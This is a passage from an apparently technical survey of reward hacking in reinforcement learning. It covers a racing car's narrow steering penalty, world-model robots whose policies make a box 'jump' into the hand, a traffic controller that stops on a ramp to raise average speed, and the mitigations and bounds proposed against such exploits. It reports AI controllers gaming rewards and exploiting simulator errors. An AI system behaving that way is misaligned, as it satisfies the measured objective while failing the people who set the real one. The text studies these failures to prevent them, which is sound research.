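### A penalty for one steering movement

Sivashangaran, Khairnar and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing*, trained a controller in simulation to drive a one-tenth-scale racing car. Earlier learned controllers had lapped quickly in simulation but swerved from side to side on real cars. The researchers attribute this to simulators that let the steering jump from full left to full right in one time step. A real steering motor needs time to turn, and such an abrupt change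 would shift the car's weight suddenly and unsettle it.

Their reward at each step was

$$r_t = 5T_t^2 - 2\cdot[\,a_t\,a_{t-1} = -1\,]$$

where $T$ is the throttle, from 0 to 1, and $a$ the steering command, from −1 to 1. The penalty of 2 points applies only when the command jumps from one extreme to the other, because only then is the product of successive commands −1. A jump from 0.99 to −0.99 costs nothing. The published formulas also limit the steering angle to 0.36 radians by cutting off larger commands. If the penalty uses the commands before this cut, a jump from 0.5 to −0.5 turns the wheels from lock to lock and also costs nothing.

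Even so, the real car drove smoothly round a right-angled corner at 1, 3 and 5 m/s. On three small tracks it lapped about 12% faster than a human driver.

Such a narrow penalty may have been enough because swerving earned no extra reward. Sivashangaran and colleagues argue that the penalty did not change performance in simulation, which suggests to them that swerving was a loophole and not the fastest way to drive. If so, swerving and smooth steering earned the same, and even a small penalty would make smooth steering earn more. With the penalty, a car at full throttle that reversed its steering at every step would earn 3 points per step instead of 5. Deterring an exploit that raises the return would take a larger penalty.

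The ablation, in which the researchers changed parts of the reward and retrained, does not test this explanation. All three versions included the steering penalty, and the claim that it left performance unchanged comes without figures. These are the average lap times in simulation:

| Reward, in addition to the steering penalty | Training track | First unseen track | Second unseen track |
|---|---|---|---|
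| $5T^2$ | 52.33 s | 33.53 s | 23.61 s |
| $5T$ | 52.90 s | 34.67 s | 25.11 s |
| $5T^2$, and −1 for a collision | 53.63 s | 37.53 s, one lap only | Failed |

The researchers conclude that a collision penalty makes the controller too cautious. But a collision already ends the episode, so a car at full throttle loses about 500 points of future reward, just as the humanoid loses its survival bonus when it falls. The one-point penalty increases the car's loss by only 0.2%. The comparison appears to use one training run for each reward, so differences between runs may explain the result better than the penalty does.

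### Better integrators and more realistic motors

Correcting the simulator removes the error, so it also prevents exploits of that error that nobody has seen yet. For the spring, a small change to the Euler method is enough, in which the program updates the velocity first and uses the new velocity to update the position. The energy then rises and falls slightly within each swing but does not build up. For the spring that swings ten times per second, the energy stays within about 7% of its starting value however long the simulation runs.

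This holds for a spring with a fixed time step and $\omega h < 2$. It does not extend to collisions, where forces change abruptly, or to simulators that change their time step, as the soft robots' simulator did.

Another option is *implicit Euler*, which calculates each step from the velocity and acceleration at the end of that step. It divides the spring's energy by $1 + \omega^2h^2$ at each step, so its error never adds energy, but the faster spring loses 98% of its energy in a second. This error is safer for training because it makes fast motion look worse than it is, though it would also penalise a robot that uses springy legs well.

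Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025) point out in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* that more accurate methods need more computing time, and training needs millions of simulated steps. A precaution that takes less computing is to test the finished controller in a finer simulation, as Ren and colleagues did for the cylinder. With explicit Euler, halving the time step roughly halves the rate at which energy appears, so an exploit that relies on this energy should become less effective. Legitimate behaviour may change too, because the time step also affects measurements such as the humanoid's joint acceleration. The test would not detect box surfing, which works at any time step.

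Motors are another common source of error. Bao and colleagues explain that simulators often treat a motor as a perfect source of torque. In a real motor, the voltage must build up current before the torque changes, and heat and the power supply limit the available torque. Controllers trained without these effects can become too aggressive or badly timed.

A realistic model of the steering motor could have replaced the steering penalty. The racing car's wheels turn through 0.72 radians from lock to lock, so a motor that turned them at 4 radians per second would take 0.18 s to reverse them fully. This delay would affect the simulated car as it would a real one. If swerving slowed the car or made it crash, the ordinary reward would already discourage it. The same would be true of reversals slightly short of full lock, but only as far as the motor model was accurate.

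### Randomised physics and random torques

Designers can also train a controller on many versions of the physics. In *domain randomisation*, the program draws new values for quantities such as mass, friction and motor strength at the start of each episode. If the ranges include the real system's values, the controller should work on that system without further training. Bao and colleagues note that designers choose these ranges largely by rules of thumb. Narrow ranges may leave out the real system, while wide ones can make the controller overcautious or the task too hard to learn.

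Randomisation works best against tricks that need exact conditions, such as two corners meeting at a particular angle. But training usually maximises the average return over all the randomised versions of the simulator, so a trick that works in only a few of them can still outscore normal behaviour. For example, if normal walking scores 100 points in every version, and a trick scores 1,000 in one version out of ten and 90 in the rest, the trick has the higher average, at 181 points.

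An error also remains if every version of the simulation shares it. For example, multiplying the spring's mass by any factor from 0.6 to 1.4 changes how fast its energy grows under explicit Euler, but the energy still grows.

Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, describe this limitation in general terms. They rewrite the equations of motion so that every randomised quantity appears as an extra torque:

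$$\text{torque needed under standard physics} = \tau_{\text{input}} + \tau_{\text{DR}}(s;\,p)$$

Here $\tau_{\text{input}}$ is the torque from the controller, $s$ the robot's state and $p$ the randomised values. The simulator's equations determine what form $\tau_{\text{DR}}$ can take. If they omit a joint's springiness, for example, no choice of mass or friction will reproduce it.

The researchers therefore replace $\tau_{\text{DR}}$ with the output of a small neural network. They never train this network, but give it new random weights at the start of each episode. The torque it adds to each joint depends on the robot's state and can reach 50 N m. The program also pushes the robot's body with forces of up to 80 N. Half of the simulated robots train without disturbance, because the robots would otherwise not learn to walk properly.

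The team compared this method with ordinary domain randomisation and with a simpler method that adds random forces. They told a simulated humanoid to walk at 0.8 m/s and measured its average speed:

| Test condition | Randomised physics | Random forces | Random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.42 m/s | 0.72 m/s | 0.83 m/s |
| Highest joint friction and damping | 0.17 m/s | 0.63 m/s | 0.72 m/s |
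| Springy joints, absent from training | 0.00 m/s | 0.06 m/s | 0.36 m/s |

The three methods performed similarly on a laboratory floor when tested on a real humanoid 1.8 m tall and weighing about 100 kg. On a soft gym mat, every controller trained with ordinary randomisation fell, some of those trained with random forces failed, and all of those trained with random networks crossed the mat.

These results are promising, but they come from only a few training runs of each method. The controllers trained with ordinary randomisation also walked slowly under standard conditions, so that method may perform better with more careful tuning.

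Cha and colleagues tested how well controllers cope with unfamiliar physics and did not try to remove a known exploit. The random torques are equally likely to act in either direction, so they do not consistently cancel an error that pushes the robot forward. An exploit that tolerates disturbance could therefore survive, especially since half of the training takes place without these torques.

### Ending the episode where the simulator is unreliable

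When designers know which conditions a simulator models inaccurately, they can keep the controller away from them. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) did this in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* for a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. Their controller, trained entirely in simulation, set the voltages of the real machine's 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times per second.

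The simulator was generally accurate, but the researchers knew it represented the plasma poorly in some conditions. Their method, which they call "learned-region avoidance", used rewards to discourage these conditions and rules that stopped the simulation, with a large negative reward, when it reached them. They used the same kind of stopping rule to enforce operating limits, such as the maximum current in a coil.

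Stopping might not be enough on its own with their reward settings. The controller could earn at most 100 points per second, or 0.01 per step. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted total of all its future reward was at most 1 point, and the horizon was only 10 ms. If stopping also carried a 100-point penalty, for example, a stop 50 ms away would still lower the return by about 0.66 points, so the controller would have a reason to avoid it well in advance.

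The simulator calculated five smaller steps for each action, and the program checked the stopping rules at each step. This prevents a controller from briefly entering a forbidden region between actions. Some detonation controllers exploited a similar gap by keeping the waves regular only when the program measured them.

The researchers also used rewards to make up for a hardware fault. When the current in a coil changed direction, the power supply could get stuck at zero if the controller commanded too little voltage. In one demonstration, the reward discouraged currents near zero, and the controller learned to raise the voltage as the current changed direction.

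In a test of basic plasma control on the real machine, the controller's average error was 0.62 kA in plasma current and 0.75 cm in plasma shape. The researchers had considered errors of 5 kA and 2 cm reasonable. They credit the successful transfer to several measures, including randomised plasma properties and models of delays and sensor noise, so the result does not show how much avoiding unreliable regions helped.

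Ending the episode when a controller enters a region where the designers distrust the simulator can prevent exploits they have not thought of, because the controller can no longer collect reward. But the designers must know where the simulator is wrong, and nobody would have thought to exclude standing on a box, for example.

### Whether a penalty removes more than the exploit already seen

Penalising a particular movement leaves the error in the simulator and can miss similar movements, as the racing penalty does. A broader penalty catches more of them but may also discourage useful behaviour. For example, if Sims had penalised all fast movements of small parts, he might have lost creatures that swam well by beating a small fin.

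A penalty can also fail because it relies on numbers from the faulty simulator. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment in which Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The score already favoured low forces on the aircraft. Some of the evolved software produced forces too large for the simulator to store. The simulator sometimes recorded these forces as zero and awarded a perfect score. A heavier penalty on the recorded force would not have helped. Ending the trial when the commanded brake pressure became too high might have helped, because the simulator can check that pressure before it calculates the force.

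Correcting the physics does not always prevent exploitation. William Punch and a group of physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and it placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their model to forbid this, but the next run found another impossible arrangement with very low energy. The physicists then ended the collaboration. Sims had more success with his corrections, perhaps because his simulator had fewer serious errors that the creatures could exploit.

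A penalty for physically impossible behaviour covers more unseen exploits than a penalty for a style of movement. At each step, the program could compare the change in a creature's energy with the work done by its joints and outside forces such as gravity, and penalise any unexplained gain. This could catch the twitching swimmers, the jumpers and the vibrating soft robots, if the program did not count the faulty collision forces as legitimate work. It would still miss box surfing, because the force that moves the agent accounts for all the energy it gains.

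## Robots trained inside learned world models

A *world model* is a network that learns from recordings to predict how a scene will change when a robot acts. Many of its errors come from situations missing from the recordings, so no one can fix them by correcting a line of code, as Karl Sims could when a bug in a hand-written physics engine threw his creatures into the air. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Robotic Manipulation*, warn that a learned simulator can be useful for ranking policies but unsafe for training them if they can exploit it. Three research teams trained robot policies inside video-generating world models in 2026, and each dealt with this danger differently.

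### How errors build up in an imagined rollout

An *imagined rollout* starts from recorded camera images. The policy chooses an action, the world model generates the next image, and another network gives that image a reward. The policy then chooses its next action from the generated image, and the cycle repeats. The policy trains on many such rollouts without moving the real robot. This method suits tasks such as folding a T-shirt, which are hard to simulate accurately with hand-written physics.

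Each generated image becomes input for the next, so errors compound. Suppose each step is faithful with probability 0.98 if all the steps before it were. A run of 5 steps would then be entirely faithful about 90% of the time, a run of 64 steps about 27% and a run of 100 steps about 13%. For a 64-step run to be entirely faithful 90% of the time, each step would have to be faithful with probability of about 0.998.

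After the first error, further errors become more likely because the model now receives an image unlike those in its recordings. The same problem arises when the policy improves and starts making movements that the recordings do not contain.

*Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) limits how far such errors can distort the return. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference between the model's next-state probabilities and the real ones, added up over all next states. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the return over $H$ steps is wrong by at most

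$$\frac{H(H-1)}{2}\,\varepsilon$$

Doubling the length of a rollout therefore roughly quadruples the possible error, while the largest possible return only doubles.

Many errors in a learned world model are harmless, such as a shadow in the wrong place. But as with the learned simulators of the four-legged robot, a controller can still learn to exploit the harmful errors even when the model is accurate on average.

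### A box that jumps into the hand

In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it off a table. They recorded 16.5 hours of unstructured "play" on the real robot and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter world model to predict the view from the robot's camera. People labelled the frames that showed the desired behaviour, and a reward network learned to recognise such frames.

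The policy found ways to earn reward without grasping anything. In one, it moved the hand into a lifting pose, and the box jumped into the hand. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and the box moved towards it as if pulled. The reward network may have been right in the first case, because the generated images did show a box in the hand. The error was in the box's predicted motion. Perhaps the recordings rarely showed a lifting pose with an empty hand, so the model learned to associate the pose with the box.

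Limiting the robot's movement did not stop the box from moving implausibly. The policy could change each joint's target by at most 0.02 radians per step, at 10 steps per second, which kept only the arm's motion plausible.

The team ran the exploiting policy on the real robot and added the recordings to the training data. They then took the model trained on the original play data, trained it further on everything collected so far, and gave it a new reward network. They did this seven times. Each round added between 0.19 and 1.00 hours of data, for a total of 4.4 hours, about a fifth of the final 20.9 hours.

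This procedure can correct errors that nobody anticipated, because training exposes them. The team also had a person explore the world model through a virtual-reality headset and collected more data where its predictions looked poor, but a person finds errors only where they think to look. A policy that exploits the model's errors may do something dangerous when run on a real robot, although reaching for a box that stays on the table is fairly harmless.

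The final policy lifted the box in 8 of 10 attempts on the real robot. The team used the same training method for two other tasks, in which a robot arm pushed a T-shaped block into position and a four-legged robot pushed a cube into a small goal:

| Policy | T-shaped block | Cube | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main method | 9/10 | 9/10 | 8/10 |
| Imitation of demonstrations | Not tested | 6/10 | 7/10 |
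| PPO in the same world model | 1/10 | 4/10 | 1/10 |
| Main method with only the small model | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 |

The imitation policy never got the cube fully into the goal, so its six successes were all attempts that left the cube just in front of the goal. For the box, the main method and imitation differed by only one success in ten attempts, which is too small a difference to show that either is better.

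Amigo and colleagues show that the retrained model no longer produces the two impossible motions, but they also do not compare real-robot success with and without the data added over the seven rounds. The need for several rounds suggests that other exploits remained after one was fixed.

In the cube task, PPO exploited the reward rather than the dynamics. Frames of useful behaviour earned 1 point, and frames with the cube in the goal earned 10. With 64-step episodes, the robot repeatedly approached the cube and backed away to collect the single points, much as the bicycle rode in circles. The main method learned the task with episodes of the same length, so the reward did not make this loop unavoidable. PPO learned a policy worth testing only after the team doubled the episode length. In Camera Dropbox, by contrast, longer horizons encouraged exploitation.

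### What "local" and "global" mean in this system

Amigo and colleagues use "global" and "local" for two networks, not for regions of space as in earlier sections. The *global* world model is the large video generator, which produces the whole imagined rollout. The *local* world model is much smaller and uses a compressed description of each image to estimate how a small change in an action would alter what happens next.

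The training method needs those estimates because it improves the policy by following derivatives. If later actions stay fixed, the effect of an action on the reward two steps later is

$$\frac{\partial r_{t+2}}{\partial a_t} = \frac{\partial r_{t+2}}{\partial s_{t+2}}\cdot\frac{\partial s_{t+2}}{\partial s_{t+1}}\cdot\frac{\partial s_{t+1}}{\partial a_t}$$

The global model supplies the states, and the local model supplies the derivatives at those states. The local model therefore only has to be accurate for one step at a time, near the images the global model has just generated.

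The division saves time and memory. For one starting state and 16 steps, calculating the derivatives took 1.5 s and 45.6 GB of memory through the global model, compared with 59 ms and 3.6 GB using the team's method. But the local model cannot replace the global one. When it also generated the rollouts, the resulting policies failed every real-robot trial. In one comparison, the local model made a cube appear that should have stayed out of view.

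The method sums reward over 16 steps and uses a critic to estimate the rest. Rollout length is set separately, and each rollout runs for 64 steps without returning to a real image, so the model's errors can compound beyond 16 steps. The last 16 steps start from an image that is already 48 generated steps away from the last real one.

### Why planning less far ahead can help

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, showed that a shorter planning horizon can give a better policy when the model comes from limited data. They distinguish the discount factor that defines the real task, $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, from a possibly smaller $\gamma$ used for planning inside the model. They define *planning loss* as the largest gap, across all starting states, between the returns of the best possible policy and the planned one, measured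 in the real system with $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$.

The argument resembles the usual explanation of overfitting. With $\gamma = 0$, only the policy that picks the largest immediate reward can be optimal, unless there are ties. As $\gamma$ rises, more policies could be optimal for some version of the dynamics, until nearly all of them could be. The more candidates there are, the greater the chance that errors in the model make a poor one look best.

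Their bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max} + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

$R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $n$ is the number of samples per state-action pair, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that could be optimal. The first term is the loss from ignoring distant rewards, which falls as $\gamma$ rises. The second is the loss from using an inaccurate model, which grows with $\gamma$ and shrinks with more data. The theorem assumes the rewards are known and nonnegative. A second theorem covers rewards estimated from data.

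Experiments on 1,000 small random problems, each with 10 states and 2 actions, were consistent with this. With 2 to 20 samples per state-action pair, the loss fell and then rose as $\gamma$ increased, and the best $\gamma$ was higher with more data.

The bound predicts the direction of this effect much better than its size. For a problem of that kind with 20 samples per pair, $\gamma_{\text{eval}} = 0.99$, rewards up to 1 and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound guarantees only that planning with $\gamma = 0$ loses at most 99.8 out of a possible 100. Larger values of $\gamma$ give no better guarantee. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calculated the bound for random problems and found that using it to choose the horizon means not planning ahead with fewer than 50,000 samples and planning over the full horizon with more than 900,000. *On shallow planning under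 partial observability* (2024) derives a bound that is tighter under certain conditions, but calculating it requires the true dynamics, which a designer does not have.

A shorter horizon would also do little about the jumping box, because the exploit is quicker than an honest grasp. Suppose, with invented timings, that the trick puts the box in the hand after 10 steps, an honest grasp takes 30, and each step with the box in the hand earns 1 point from then on. The trick is then worth 22% more than the honest grasp at $\gamma = 0.99$, and about eight times as much at $\gamma = 0.9$. A short horizon could exclude the camera trick in the grid world because that trick took longer than the intended plan.

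Even setting $\gamma = 0$ would not fully protect these robots from errors in the learned dynamics. The earlier result that such errors cannot change the ranking of policies at $\gamma = 0$ assumes that the reward depends only on the current state and action. In all three 2026 systems, a network calculates the reward from the images generated after the action, so if the box jumps into the hand in the next image, the false success is rewarded immediately.

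### Short rollouts from real states

Designers can shorten the rollouts without shortening the horizon. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) start many *branched rollouts* from states that the real system has visited. They run each for only $k$ steps in the model, and a critic estimates the later rewards.

They prove that the real return $\eta$ of a policy is at least the return $\eta^{\text{branch}}$ under this scheme minus a correction. After collecting terms, the version that uses the model's error under the current policy is

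$$\eta \ge \eta^{\text{branch}} - 2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{k\,\epsilon_m}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward, and both errors are *total variation distances*, which measure how much two sets of probabilities differ on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy error $\epsilon_\pi$ is the largest distance in any state between the action probabilities of the current policy and those of the policy that collected the data. The model error $\epsilon_m$ is the distance between the predicted and real probabilities of the next state, averaged over the states that the current policy visits at each time step.

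Longer rollouts reduce the first term, because less of the behaviour comes from the old policy, but they increase the second. A one-step rollout gives a better bound than no rollout exactly when $\epsilon_m < \epsilon_\pi$, meaning that the model's error is smaller than the difference between the old and new policies.

A designer rarely knows $\epsilon_m$ for the current policy, because the recordings come from an earlier one. Janner and colleagues first proved a bound that uses only the error on the old data. Following this bound literally would always mean choosing $k = 0$, which is not using the model at all. Their measurements then showed that with more training data, the model's error grew more slowly as the policy changed, which supports using the more favourable bound.

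Even that bound is loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $r_{\max} = 1$, $\epsilon_m = 0.02$ and $\epsilon_\pi = 0.05$, the correction is smallest for rollouts of about 91 steps, but it is still about 760, while the largest possible return is 100. For rollouts of 16 steps, reducing each of the correction's two terms to 5 points would require a model error of about 0.0016 and a policy error of about 0.0003, which means the policy would hardly have changed since it collected the data.

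The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule gradually raised the rollout length $k$ from 1 to 15, but single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, although the model was still fairly accurate at that length, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate to be useful. The method also learned much faster than training without a model. On a simulated four-legged robot, it performed as well after 300,000 real steps as a method without a model did after 3 million.

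Janner and colleagues checked for exploitation by comparing a trained policy's returns in the model with its returns in the environment. The two were closely correlated on Hopper, and the model tended to underestimate the return across all the tasks. The policies therefore seem to have gained little from the model's errors.

Very short rollouts can make the best policy shortsighted if no critic accounts for what happens after they end, as an example in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows. The right length may also vary between states. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019) learn how much error accumulates around each state and plan less far ahead where it is large. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) instead limits each rollout by the model's estimate of its own uncertainty.

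### Starting near the decisive moment

In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to *vision-language-action* (VLA) policies. These networks turn a camera image and a written instruction into robot actions. The team first trains a policy on demonstrations, then improves it with reinforcement learning inside a video model.

A robot may spend most of an episode approaching an object, then succeed or fail during a short grasp. If the grasp comes at step 200 and the world model predicts each step accurately with probability 0.98, a rollout from the beginning reaches the grasp without error about 2% of the time. Starting 10 steps before the grasp raises this to 82%. *WoVR* therefore starts some rollouts from recorded images near the point where the original policy usually fails. The designers choose one such point for each task, so it may become less useful once the policy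 starts failing elsewhere.

The second measure resembles the seven rounds of correction on the G1. The team trained the world model on 1,500 recorded attempts by the original policy, improved the policy inside it, and then updated the model with 1,000 recorded attempts by the improved policy. This keeps the recordings close to the current policy, which keeps $\epsilon_\pi$ small in the bound above. Before the update, success in the world model kept rising while success in the test environment lagged behind, but the two agreed better afterwards.

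The team tested these measures on two sets of tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms. The starting policy had learned from one demonstration per task:

| Training | Average success |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 50.0% |
| World model from 1,500 attempts by the original policy | 75.8% |
| World model from 2,500 attempts by the original policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 original and 1,000 improved attempts, all rollouts from the beginning | 79.7% |
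| The same data, with some rollouts from near the decisive moment | 82.5% |

Recording attempts by the improved policy added 5 percentage points over recording the same number by the original policy. Starting near the decisive moment added 2.8 points. Both gains are small compared with the gain from training in the world model at all, and variation between training runs could account for some of the difference.

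Across all four LIBERO task sets, *WoVR* raised average success from 40.5% to 69.5%. WMPO, an earlier method that also trains inside a video model, reached 50.9%. Reinforcement learning directly in the benchmark, with the same number of attempts, reached 44.6%. On the set with the longest tasks, *WoVR* raised success from 13.8% to 35.8%, while WMPO did not improve it.

The gains carried over to real robots. On a Franka arm, the average success rate over three tasks rose from 51.1% to 80.0%, compared with 64.5% for WMPO. On the less precise AgileX Piper arm, it rose from 15.5% to 28.9%, compared with 18.9%. Each task had 30 attempts, so the improvement on the Franka is much too large to be due to chance in the test attempts, but the evidence from the Piper is weaker.

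### Penalties for an uncertain model

Instead of limiting rollouts, a designer can subtract reward wherever the model is likely to be wrong. MOPO, which Yu, Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2020 for learning from a fixed set of recordings, uses the reward

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where $u$ estimates the model's error for that state and action, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that $u$ is never smaller than the total variation distance between the predicted and real next states. A wrong prediction can then overstate the later return by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times that distance. With $\lambda = \gamma/(1-\gamma)$, the penalised return in the model is therefore never higher than the policy's real return.

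This penalty would remove the incentive to exploit the jumping box. If the model predicts with certainty that the box jumps and it never does, the distance is 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the penalty is then 99 points, as much as all later rewards could be worth. However, a slightly wrong model, with a distance of 0.02 at every step, would incur a penalty of 1.98 points per step, more than the largest reward. In practice, designers choose a smaller $\lambda$ by trial and error, so the guarantee no longer holds.

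MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues published in the same year, trains several models on the same recordings and ends the rollout with a low reward when their predictions disagree by more than a threshold. This resembles the tokamak's stopping rules, except that MOReL uses disagreement between the models, instead of an expert's judgment, to identify where the simulator is unreliable.

Both methods depend on the uncertainty estimate. If the recordings never show an empty hand in a lifting pose, several networks may all predict the same jump, which would make the uncertainty look low. Using the G1, Amigo and colleagues generated several predictions for each of 64 unseen recordings and compared their spread with their actual error. The ratio of spread to error would be 1 if the two matched, but it was 0.665 for the global model and 0.275 for the local one, which they describe as confidently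 wrong. A penalty based on this spread would be too small for both models, even though these recordings did not come from a policy searching for errors.

### Less reward for hallucinated segments

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, train a separate network to judge the world model's output. They build on *WoVR*, whose video model generates eight images at a time. To create training examples, they generated segments from recorded actions and compared them with the real video using four measures, which cover image features, depth, motion and picture quality. The network learns to predict a combined score $H$ from 0 (reliable) to 1 (hallucinated) without seeing the real video. The reward $R$ for a segment then becomes

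$$\hat R = (1-\alpha H)\,R$$

The detector works fairly well on its own. People judged 18 of 50 test segments to be hallucinated. Given one hallucinated and one faithful segment, the detector scored the hallucinated one higher about 94% of the time. A score based on picture quality alone did so 31% of the time, worse than guessing, so a sharp image is not evidence that a segment is faithful.

The penalty is weaker than the detector. The main experiments use $\alpha = 0.3$, so a completely hallucinated success still keeps 70% of its reward, while an honest failure earns nothing. The learning algorithm weakens the penalty further. It runs a group of rollouts, subtracts the group's average reward from each and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one rollout in a group of eight earns a hallucinated success worth $x$ and the other seven earn nothing, the result for the first is

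$$\frac{x - x/8}{x/\sqrt 8} \approx 2.47$$

This is the same whether $x$ is 1 or 0.7, so the penalty has no effect in such a group. The penalty matters when another rollout genuinely succeeds. It then changes the scores from 1.62 each to 1.96 for the genuine success and 1.21 for the hallucinated one, so training favours the genuine success but still reinforces the other.

The penalty can also miss an error that occurs before the reward. If the box jumps into the hand in one segment and the success reward comes two segments later, the first segment has no reward to reduce. The later segment may look faithful because it starts with the box already in the hand. MOPO's penalty would apply when the box jumps.

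Chen and colleagues compared success rates on three sets of LIBERO tasks. Their version of *WoVR* leaves out the update with recordings of the improved policy. It is also the version of their own system without the hallucination detector:

| Tasks | Demonstrations only | WMPO | *WoVR* without the update | *HaWMPO* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 61.5% | 67.8% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Goal | 48.2% | 54.6% | 64.0% | 61.6% |
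| Object | 36.3% | 48.0% | 49.6% | 52.2% |
| Average | 48.7% | 56.8% | 60.9% | 63.7% |

The detector clearly helped on the Spatial tasks, raising success by at least 8 points at every reported stage. The gain on Object is less certain, because success without the detector varied between 49.6% and 54.2% during training. On Goal, the detector slightly reduced success. Raising $\alpha$ to 1 increased success there to 66.2%, which suggests that the usual penalty was too weak for those tasks. However, choosing $\alpha$ by its benchmark score favours the method.

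A real G1 robot had to place a tissue in a box and headphones on a stand. *HaWMPO* succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts, *WoVR* in 29 and the policy trained only on demonstrations in 27. Chance could easily explain differences of this size, and Chen and colleagues call the results preliminary.

### Can the bounds guide these systems?

The bounds are too loose for choosing a rollout length or certifying a policy for any of these robots. They guarantee almost nothing even for small problems with moderate errors, and they are weaker for video. The bound of Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues needs several samples of every state and action, but a camera on a moving robot almost never records exactly the same image twice.

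Total variation distance is also a poor measure of error in predicted images. If the model predicts every image slightly too bright, the predicted and real images may never match exactly, in which case the distance is 1. The distance is also 1 if the model wrongly predicts that the box jumps across the table. The bounds of Janner and colleagues treat these errors alike, although the first hardly affects the robot and the second ruins the policy. A useful bound would have to measure errors in what affects the task, such as the position of the box, and remain valid as training steers the policy towards exceptions.

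The theory still gives sensible general advice, which is to start from real states, keep the recordings close to the current policy and look further ahead only as the model improves. *WoVR* follows the first two recommendations, and its experiments partly support them. But Jiang, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they have no bound on how much worse a policy trained in their model may perform than the best policy for the real environment.

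Even a modest number of real trials can give a range for a policy's success rate that does not depend on the world model's accuracy. The G1 lifted the box in 8 of 10 attempts, which puts its success rate between about 44% and 97%, with 95% confidence. *WoVR* reports 72 successes in 90 attempts on the Franka arm, which gives a narrower range of about 71% to 87%. These ranges apply only to the tested policy under similar conditions.

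## Insulin and traffic controllers trained on an imperfect measure

The true objective of a traffic or medical controller is often harder to observe than whether a robot has lifted a box, so designers train on something easier to measure. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied what happens as controllers trained this way become more capable. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for simulated traffic, insulin dosing, pandemic restrictions and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy and scored them on the true objective, which they did not use in training.

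| Task | Fault in the proxy reward | True objective fell in larger networks | Sudden drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty on acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty on lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Health cost given too little weight | No | No |
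| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement given too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

### A car that stops on the ramp

In the merging task, cars from a ramp join a highway. Most cars follow a standard model of human driving, and the learned controller sets the acceleration of the rest. It receives the position and speed of each car it controls and of the cars just ahead and behind. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy reward is the average speed of all the cars.

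Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway slightly. Larger networks stopped their car on the ramp and never merged. For example, suppose 20 highway cars travel at 25 m/s and would slow to 23 m/s to let one car in. The average speed of all 21 cars is 23 m/s if the car merges and $20 \times 25 / 21 \approx 23.8$ m/s if it stops. Stopping therefore earns a higher reward at every step, even though the stopped car's commuting time grows without limit.

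Pan and colleagues varied the number of network parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. In the merging task, the true objective fell suddenly at a certain network size, when the controller switched from merging to stopping. They call such a change a *phase transition*. A designer who tested only small networks would have had little warning of it.

They also varied how finely the controller could set its acceleration, by rounding each command to the nearest multiple of a chosen value. With finer control, the proxy reward stayed about the same and performance on the true objective got worse. They varied training time on Riverraid, using a proxy that gave smooth movement too little weight. Proxy and true reward rose together at first, but the true reward fell with further training. The table lists no such fall for larger networks with what appears to be the same proxy,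 so varying only one kind of capability can miss a fault that varying another would reveal.

Greater capability did not always do harm. When Pan and colleagues rewarded the Riverraid plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger networks survived longer and also scored more points. Some agents instead exploited a simulator bug that held the plane still at the start of the level.

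### More insulin for less risk

The insulin controller chooses a dose every five minutes, using the patient's glucose readings and doses from the previous four hours. The proxy reward is based on a medical measure of the risk of dangerously low glucose. The true objective is the expected cost of treatment, including emergency visits, for a patient who has trouble paying for it.

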